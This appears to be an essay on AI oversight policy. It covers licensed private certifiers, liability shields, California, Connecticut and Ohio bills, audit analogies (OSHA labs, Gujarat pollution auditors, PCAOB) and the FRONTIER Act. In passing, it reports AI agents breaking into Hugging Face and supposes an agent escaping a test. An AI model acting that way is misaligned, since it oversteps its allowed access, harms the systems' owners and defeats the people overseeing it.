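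An accident can change an industry without being deadly, but it has to frighten people. Three Mile Island seriously hurt hardly anyone, but about 140,000 people left their homes around the plant. Everyone in New York noticed when the power went out in 2003. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents alarmed experts and helped create the conditions for the accord, but most people would have noticed nothing. It would be better not to wait for an AI accident on the scale of the blackout, especially since the first one might be much worse.

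The oil spill commission liked the INPO model but warned that oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear operators, changed it faster and had more secrets to protect from each other. AI is closer to oil drilling than to nuclear power in these respects. The commission also urged oil companies to keep any safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, their lobbying group, but in 2011 they set one up inside it.

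A full peer review of Tern Labs, the imaginary maker of the infusion-pump model, would put engineers from its closest rivals in its offices for two weeks, where they could learn things far more valuable than a better way to maintain a pump. Anthropic would not let METR publish some of its evidence about AI-driven research because it feared helping competitors. Permanent reviewers with no job to return to at a rival would be less likely to pass on secrets, but their knowledge of the newest models would become outdated sooner.

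Incident reporting would be easier to copy. If one of Tern's agents escaped from a test, the company could tell a shared office within six business days what had failed, without having to include the model's design. The office could remove Tern's name and warn the other developers, who could then check their own test systems for the same flaw before their agents found it.

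## Proposals for government-licensed private certifiers

Other proposals would have the government license several private bodies to oversee AI and let developers choose among them. INPO and NERC, by contrast, have no competitors in their industries.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a regulatory market. They described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

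Under these proposals, the government would choose the outcomes that firms must achieve and license private regulators whose methods achieve them. A private regulator, which could be a business or a nonprofit, would turn the outcomes into technical requirements and check that its clients meet them. A firm would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch later.

Suppose the government decides that AI models must not make attacks on hospital equipment more common. One private regulator might require filters and try to get around them every month. Another might scan customers' conversations for signs of an attack. Tern Labs, the imaginary developer whose model can break into infusion pumps, could hire whichever regulator cost less or interfered less with its work.

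Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since each must achieve the outcomes that the government set. This works only if the government can measure those outcomes. It can roughly count attacks on hospitals, but it can't wait for pandemics to happen before judging whether a regulator is preventing them. Hadfield and Clark also accept that officials would need the expertise to judge private regulators, and that losing a license would have to be a realistic threat. The government would no longer have to write technical rules, but it would still need to hire people who understand the models, and CAISI has found such hiring difficult.

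### Dean Ball's bargain

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, adapted the idea for frontier developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball made joining voluntary and offered developers a reward for it, which is protection from some lawsuits. The plan has five steps:

1. Congress or a state legislature creates a commission. A federal one might include the director of NIST, along with outside experts whom Congress and the president appoint.
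2. Private bodies apply for licenses. The commission checks their technical ability and their independence from the industry, and can license as many as it likes.
3. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards, certifies developers that opt in, and audits them once a year.
4. While a developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone and for which the victim can claim compensation.
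5. The commission periodically audits the certifiers. It can revoke a certifier's license for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

Ball proposes certifying companies instead of individual models because developers update their models almost weekly. This would also give the certifier authority over models that developers use only internally, which most of the federal schemes have left out.

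A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply, and developers would remain liable for what their own systems do during testing. Even if certified, OpenAI could therefore still have faced a lawsuit from Hugging Face over the agents that broke in.

Ball argues that developers should be protected because AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and the victim of a phone scam cannot sue the phone company. Lawyers also tend to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another is more to blame. Ball also notes that roughly half the money awarded in tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs, and that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would end up writing the first standards.

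The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone line only carries the scammer's words, while Tern's model could supply a working attack that the attacker didn't know how to write. So it seems fair to ask whether Tern took reasonable care. Ball points out that the industries with this protection are often among the most heavily regulated in the country. They gave up freedom in exchange for it, so the value of a similar bargain for AI developers depends on how good the certification is.

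### Would Tern certify?

The following numbers are invented to show how a developer might decide. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone misuses Tern's model and causes $1 billion in damage. If that happens, a court has a 30 percent chance of making Tern pay for all of it. Tern's expected damages are then

0.02 × 0.30 × $1 billion = $6 million a year.

The table compares four legal rules, in millions of dollars a year. Certification costs $5 million in fees, staff time and delays. Legal fees add another $3 million.

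| Tern's choice | Certification | Expected damages | Legal fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay uncertified | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Certify under Ball's protection, which fails in one winning case out of ten | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Certify where courts presume that Tern was careful, which halves the victims' chance of winning | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Certify where a court may consider the certificate, which cuts that chance from 30 to 27 percent | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 13.4 |

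Tern saves $2.4 million by certifying under Ball's plan but loses money by certifying under either of the two weaker rules. It might still certify under those rules if a billion-dollar judgment would bankrupt it, or if hospitals refused to buy an uncertified model. But a modest change in the legal benefit of certifying can determine whether any company joins.

The expected harm to the public is $20 million a year, of which Tern would pay $6 million if it stayed uncertified and $0.6 million under Ball's protection. Certification would have to cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent to keep the uncompensated harm from rising. If only half of any award reached the victims, a cut to about 1.7 percent would be enough. Certification might well reduce the risk that much, but nobody has measured its effect.

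### How California's bill lost its reward

In March 2025 a California bill, SB 813, offered developers more protection than Ball had proposed. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom. The state attorney general would license the certifiers, which the bill called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations." If one of them had certified a model, a plaintiff could win damages for an injury the model caused only if the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

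The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, gives an example of how the bill could limit liability. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer because both were merely negligent. Under Ball's plan, the company that ran the cars would not have this protection.

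Trial lawyers and children's advocates opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, also opposed it, even though it would have shielded companies from lawsuits. The Chamber thought terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise. TechNet preferred established standards organizations and worried that industry would have too little say.

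Fathom had told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations, itself among them, were qualified to become certifiers. It was asking the state to create a license that it hoped to hold, though it avoids one conflict of interest by taking no money from corporations, including AI developers.

The bill changed repeatedly over the next 17 months:

- In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the near-immunity with a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful until the victim produced evidence against it.
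- By January 2026 the presumption was gone from the official summary in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). A new state commission would choose the certifiers, now called independent verification organizations. TechNet complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives."
- By July the commission was also supposed to write two sets of standards, one for obeying state law and a harder one for going well beyond it. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough to do this for every industry.
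- The final version dropped the commission and both sets of standards.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can qualify as verification organizations and lose that status (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues a developer, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts could probably have considered such an audit anyway, so the law gives audited developers almost no additional legal benefit.

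The scheme is voluntary and offers no reward for taking part, so McNerney overstated the law's importance by calling it a landmark in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but it could matter later. Several California bills, including the 2025 transparency law SB 53, required outside audits in earlier versions but lost the requirement before they passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could audit and by what standards. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405, signed the same day as SB 813, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Together the two laws begin to supply the missing rules, which would give a future legislature that wanted compulsory audits one less reason to wait.

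### Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio

Fathom also took the idea to other states, and Connecticut went furthest in putting it into practice. In May 2026, its legislature passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five verification organizations. If a private person sues a verified developer over an injury, the developer can show the court its certificate, but only if the verifier was approved to check for that kind of injury. The certificate has no effect in cases brought by the state (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot starts in October 2027, and the state has to evaluate it by the end of 2028. Those 15 months will show whether developers join, but probably not whether certification prevents harm, because serious misuse of AI is rare.

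Virginia's bill would originally have created licenses for verifiers, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). Lawmakers reduced it to a study, and the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a report by November 1, 2026.

Ohio's H.B. 628 is the closest to Ball's bargain. The attorney general would license verifiers for specific risks, and a verified developer would be presumed not liable for injuries from those risks. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026), a victim could overcome that presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim would have to show that the developer caused the injury by, for example, acting recklessly or misleading the verifier. The bill was introduced in December 2025 and was still in a House committee the following summer.

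| Question | Ball's plan | Ohio's H.B. 628 | California's SB 813, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Each certifier | Each verifier, in a plan that the attorney general approves | Auditors propose their own methods; the agency identifies existing standards |
| Who does the checking? | The certifier, at least once a year | The licensed verifier | A designated auditor, if a developer hires one |
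| Who pays? | Not specified, but certifiers compete on cost | Not specified; verifiers report their funding | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| Is joining compulsory? | No | No | No |
| What happens to a firm that refuses or fails? | It can be sued as before | It can be sued as before | Nothing |
| Who oversees the overseer? | A government commission | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |

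The bills that became law offered little or no protection from lawsuits, while the one with strong protection has stalled. Four states are too few to prove that the protection was the obstacle, and Ohio's legislature may just be slower, but opponents in California explicitly objected to the protection. Fathom (2026) reported broad support for licensing, including a vote of 84 to 14 in Virginia's lower house. A federal draft bill of June 2026 also kept licensed verifiers but required large developers to be audited by them.

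### The Harvard alternative

The Dynamic Governance Model, the Harvard plan for jointly written standards and private auditors, would keep existing liability in place. Carvão and colleagues developed it by interviewing industry leaders and members of Congress and analyzing 150 AI bills. Its auditors would apply shared standards, whereas Ball wants certifiers to try competing ones.

A common standard makes it harder for auditors to attract clients by requiring less of them. Auditors could still win business by checking less carefully, and a bad standard would affect the whole industry at once. Ball's competing standards would be more likely to produce a better method, which is an advantage in a field with so few proven tests. The shortage of proven tests is also a reason to be cautious about granting legal protection to everyone who meets any one of those standards.

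### Who would hire a strict certifier?

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff predicted a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract business. A field experiment in India supports this concern, since pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

Under Ball's proposal, if a developer's model causes a disaster because of poor oversight, the commission can revoke the certifier's license, and every developer that certifier approved loses its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known for leniency.

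In Tern's case, the threat of losing a license would probably have to be very credible. Suppose a lax certifier costs Tern $2 million a year, and a strict one costs $5 million and never loses its license. If the lax certifier loses its license, Tern pays for its own lawsuits for the rest of that year. Even if this happens at the start of the year, the lax certifier is cheaper unless its yearly chance of losing its license is above about 40 percent. And if that certifier covered half the industry, a commission might hesitate to revoke its license over one developer's accident, because doing so would expose all of its clients to lawsuits.

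*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to look for a better incentive. In its model, the government pays private regulators, and companies learn how much effort the regulators make. Paying only for the violations a regulator catches works badly, because regulators earn nothing once companies comply and so have little reason to keep looking for better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behavior they should have caught. This would give certifiers income that didn't depend on pleasing developers, but someone would have to discover what they had missed. The model also assumes that every developer must hire a regulator, which neither Ball's plan nor any of the state laws requires.

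### Protection before proof

Hadfield and Clark make achieving the government's outcomes a condition of the license. Ball would grant developers protection as soon as a certifier was licensed, and lawmakers would set measurable targets, such as a maximum number of injuries, only later, as data accumulated. A developer under Ball's proposal could therefore be protected for years by meeting standards that nobody had shown to reduce harm. The Judiciary Committee's staff feared that developers would do just enough to get the certificate and then stop looking for new dangers.

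The best reply is that waiting would leave courts to decide what a careful developer does, and they might have even less evidence than certifiers would. Ball also suggests softening the protection by limiting it to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or by making it a presumption that victims could overcome. A cap would keep developers liable for the disasters that worry people most, but it would also give them less reason to join.

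Ohio's bill partly addresses the objection by requiring each applicant to name the risks it will check and set a measurable target for each. The attorney general would have to revoke a license if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete, or if a verified model caused serious harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to prevent. But until something goes wrong, the attorney general would mostly have to judge the verifier's plan as written.

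### Too few testers

Several business groups opposing AB 1405 described the field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent." They had an interest in avoiding audits, but Fathom itself estimated that only a handful of organizations were qualified. With two or three certifiers, there would be little competition, and if one lost its license, its clients might not find another.

Independence rules would make certifiers more trustworthy but worsen the staff shortage. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' employees to sell any shares in AI developers, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

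Supporters can reasonably reply that few people will start an auditing firm before there is a market for its work. A state license might create that market. But California's current license is voluntary and offers almost no reward, so it creates much less demand than a law like Illinois's, which requires annual audits. BSA, a software trade group, also warned in August 2026 that California's rules could diverge from international standards, which would divide the few available auditors among different requirements.

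### What lawsuits reveal

If Tern had protection and someone used its model to attack a hospital, a judge might dismiss the case before Tern had to hand over any documents. The public might never learn that its engineers had found the problem before launch. The exception for recklessness is meant to protect victims, but they would struggle to prove that Tern had been reckless because the evidence would be in Tern's files.

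Ball doubts that courts provide much evidence, since nearly all tort cases are settled or dismissed without a trial. But a case can reveal documents without reaching a verdict. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies made millions of internal documents public, even though the largest cases settled.

Certifiers could replace some of this information and might find problems before anyone was hurt. Ohio's bill would require them to publish yearly reports on the abilities of the models they checked, the risks they saw, and whether developers made the repairs the certifiers ordered. The reports would give most of this in aggregate and could leave out trade secrets. California kept the lawsuits but requires much less reporting. Its verification organizations must describe their methods and changes in their funding each year, without saying what they found in any model.

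## Private testers paid by the firms they check

Under most of the certifier proposals, a developer would choose and pay the firm that checks it. Makers of electrical equipment and publicly traded companies already do this. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did too, until four economists tested a different arrangement with half of them.

### How a mixer gets its safety mark

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets employers use many kinds of equipment only if a private laboratory has certified it. In 1988, the agency adopted rules for recognizing these laboratories. UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, is the best known, and its competitors include Intertek and CSA Group. The requirement covers electrical products and 36 other types of equipment, according to OSHA's *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2026).

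Suppose a company makes dough mixers for bakeries. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company would ask one or more laboratories for a price and a date, without contacting OSHA. The laboratory it hires tests the mixer against a published standard, for instance by measuring how much current reaches the metal casing. If the mixer passes, the company can put the laboratory's mark on it. The laboratory also inspects the factory to check that later mixers match the one it tested.

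OSHA has authority over employers but not over manufacturers. It can fine a bakery for using an uncertified mixer, which gives makers a strong commercial reason to get their mixers certified. A similar rule for AI could require American hospitals to use only certified models. The rule would apply even to a hospital running a Chinese model with public weights.

### Who checks the laboratories

Under eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, a recognized laboratory must be "completely independent" of the manufacturers whose products it tests. Taken literally, this requirement is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's dependence on those manufacturers' fees. Since its *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019), OSHA has instead asked whether a laboratory can identify and control risks to its impartiality.

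To recognize a laboratory, OSHA reviews its application, usually visits it, publishes a preliminary finding and takes public comments for at least 30 days. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the standards and sites that OSHA has approved. OSHA audits the laboratories regularly and charges them the full cost, calculated as staff hours times an hourly rate, plus travel. These laboratories, too, pay their inspector, but they can't choose a more lenient one.

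If a laboratory falls short, OSHA first gives it a chance to fix the problem. After that, revocation takes effect in 60 days unless the laboratory makes the corrections or asks for a hearing, where OSHA has to prove its case. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL’s status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* reported that Applied Research Laboratories, a Florida company, did neither to the agency's satisfaction and lost its recognition in January 2008. The company regained recognition ten years later.

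OSHA's *Organizations No Longer Recognized* lists only one other revocation, in 2011, and one refusal to renew, in 2008. Three removals since the first recognition in 1989 could mean that the laboratories are good or that OSHA is reluctant to punish them.

### A test that anyone can repeat

A lenient laboratory ought to attract customers, so the system's survival is a little surprising. The most likely reason is that a laboratory cannot quietly make the test easier, because standards organizations write it after hearing from industry, users, consumers and officials. If UL passed a mixer with a live casing, a competitor could repeat the measurement and get a different result, which would hurt UL's reputation.

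OSHA also won't list a document as a standard if it only explains how to run a single test, because a standard has to state the safety requirements for a type of product. Most AI benchmarks, including CAISI's hacking tasks, would not qualify.

OSHA is slow to update its list of product-testing standards. In September 2025 it proposed removing 16 standards that their publishers had already withdrawn. Nobody commented, but the change still didn't take effect until February 2026, almost five months later. That pace is adequate for products like mixers but may be too slow for AI.

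### The Gujarat experiment

Factory pollution is also measurable, but Gujarat's auditors still got it wrong on a large scale, despite seemingly strict rules. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, took readings and reported to the state pollution board. The board had to recertify each audit team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three consecutive years. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

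Audit prices were so low that some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

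1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The experiment called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

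Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution from the plants' pipes and chimneys.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |
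| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when 59 percent actually did. They favored readings slightly below the limit, which attract less attention than very low ones. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit.

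Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement didn't come from hiring auditors who were more honest.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations.

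The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. Those plants were the most likely to be punished. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent.

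Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, and warned that both figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Accounting after Enron

American companies still choose their own auditors, but a public body now inspects those auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning consulting fees from the company. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to inspect auditors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to force companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt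 the idea.

The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. According to the SEC (2026), its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, most of which comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers. The PCAOB therefore does not depend on any one of the clients that auditors rely on for income.

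Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) review a selection of each firm's audits. The most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed off without enough evidence, though the audited company's accounts may still have been correct. The board publishes these findings, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem. It published such criticisms from two reports in September (PCAOB, 2026). AI auditing could use the same rule for flaws like the one in Tern Labs' infusion-pump model.

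The deficiency rate of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) has varied widely. It was 12 percent in 2020 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported an even higher rate, 66 percent, for auditors of brokerages.

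### Is 8 percent believable?

Ernst & Young's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 6,000. The earlier trend would have brought the four firms to between 14 and 17 percent. Firms can challenge draft reports in private, and the article suggests that the board, or perhaps the SEC, removed findings after the firms complained. The board had dated all four reports the same day a year earlier, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks and Ernst & Young's came last.

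The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The board's acting chair announced better preliminary results in 2025, before the current leadership arrived. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the industry's view, credits the firms with fixing problems that earlier inspections found. The poor results at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that inspectors had not become lenient with every firm, but they would also fit the suspicion if only the biggest firms had the influence to get findings removed.

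The board's situation adds to these doubts. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget by 9.4 percent. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, knows auditing well, but he now oversees inspections of Ernst & Young, where he worked for 40 years before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026).

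Discipline has weakened too. The board brought 37 cases in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). The SEC is building its own group to pursue auditors, which may take over much of this work, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). The board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and in August it planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). But Logothetis wants a permanent program for inspecting brokerages' auditors by early 2027.

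### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers paid, had the same conflict of interest and a much less reliable test. Before the financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage bonds that lost much of their value once homeowners stopped paying.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to the conflict of interest as a cause. In one, a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other found that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more in their grades for the same company when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

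A mortgage bond's rating was a forecast about a fairly new product, not a measurement, so a generous rating looked like a difference of opinion until the defaults began. Judging whether an AI model is safe is more like rating those bonds than testing a kitchen mixer.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

| Question | OSHA's laboratories | Gujarat's new rules | Company audits |
|---|---|---|---|
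| Who writes the standard? | Standards organizations | Government | The PCAOB, for how to audit |
| Who does the checking? | A laboratory the maker picks | An auditor assigned at random | An accounting firm the company picks |
| Who pays? | The maker | A central pool | The company |
| Is joining compulsory? | For employers who use the product | Yes, though about 30 percent of plants filed no report | Yes, for public companies |
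| What happens to a firm that refuses or fails? | No mark, and few customers | Anything from a warning letter to loss of power | It may be unable to keep its stock listing |
| Who oversees the overseer? | OSHA | The pollution board, with backchecks | The PCAOB, then the SEC |

The best evidence supports random assignment, pooled fees and backchecks only in combination, because the experiment introduced them together. Each probably depends on the others. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody rechecked it, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if plants did the hiring. California's new law on AI auditors still leaves the hiring to the developer.

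Bonuses for accuracy also seem to have helped. Reported pollution jumped when they began, but they started at all the plants under the new rules at once, so there was no comparison group. The evidence for public inspection of auditors is weaker. Inspections have exposed much poor work, but nobody has compared inspected auditors with similar uninspected ones, and the PCAOB's recent history shows that inspection results can quickly become hard to trust.

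### Carrying them over to AI

Pooled fees would be the easiest arrangement to copy. A levy on AI developers could fund auditors at a fixed rate, much as the fee on public companies funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

Random assignment is harder for AI because there are so few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Drawing lots among three AI auditors would still take the choice away from Tern. But an auditor needs months to learn how a developer works, so yearly draws would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields such as finance, and the same would make sense for AI.

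Developers have power over auditors because they control access as well as pay, so an assigned auditor would also need a legal right to enter. METR does not have that right at Anthropic.

Backchecks would need the most redesign. In Gujarat, the colleges that did them used the same equipment and methods as the auditors. Suppose Tern's auditor reports that the model never broke into an infusion pump, but a second tester gets it to break in one time in five. The first auditor may have lied or been worse at writing prompts, or Tern may have updated the model between the two tests. Saving the exact model version and the auditor's full records would let the second tester rerun the same test. This would catch invented results, but not a weak test that the auditor ran honestly.

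There would also be too few audits to score auditors fairly. The Gujarat researchers compared more than 1,000 pairs of readings, but if six AI developers each released five major models a year, rechecking 20 percent of the audits would mean only six backchecks, or two for each of three auditors. With numbers that small, rechecking every audit would be better.

Tests would need to be replaced much faster than OSHA replaces its standards. Five months is more than half of DeepSeek's estimated lag behind the best American models. If a standard specified the exact hacking tasks, they could become too easy before an agency had finished taking comments on it. The law could instead specify what testers must find out, such as whether a model can break into hospital equipment unaided, and let them change the tasks. But two auditors would then get different results more often, so a developer would have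 more to gain from choosing between them.

Accurate audits help only if someone acts on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the pollution board might cut off their electricity. Under the White House accord, an auditor who found the pump problem would report it to a committee of Tern's own board.

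## The FRONTIER Act and the deadlock in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The bill would make the largest AI developers hire outside auditors, called verifiers, that are licensed by the government. The verifiers would send their findings to the Commerce Department as well as to the developer. Much of the fight over the bill concerns a provision that would stop states from making their own rules on the same subjects.

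### Why state law dominates the argument

Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, so the binding rules come from states. A developer that dislikes them can fight them state by state or ask Congress for a federal law that displaces them all. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

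Supporters of preemption first tried to get it without offering federal rules in return. A large budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then tried executive action. Because a president cannot repeal a state law, Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" ones off from part of a federal broadband program. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states," as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues reported in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). By about May the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of onerous state laws, due within 90 days, had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance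 Is Being Built in Real Time*.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation can displace a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. By then Colorado had replaced its law with a milder one, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. The suits may have sped up the change, though Colorado's politicians had wanted to revise the law for some time.

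On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Its four pages of recommendations favored existing agencies over a new AI regulator and had no legal force. The White House had more success with direct pressure in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a frontier safety law. On February 12, it wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable." The bill had cleared a state House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

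### The state laws at stake

Three states have frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a written plan for finding and reducing severe risks) and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits.

These laws are similar, which weakens the complaint about a confusing patchwork, at least for frontier safety. A developer that reported every serious incident to all three states within 72 hours would probably meet each deadline. But it would still answer to three sets of officials, and a fourth state could define an incident differently. The laws also affect the bargaining in Washington, because a weak federal law with strong preemption would make these states give up protections they already have.

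### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered frontier safety, job training, cybersecurity and research. Its safety duties would have applied to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue that had trained a frontier model (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

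The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is ten times its present budget. The draft would only have authorized the money, so Congress would still have had to provide it in a separate spending bill.

The draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. The override extended well beyond safety laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that it would

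 cover a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of the state's law on watermarks.

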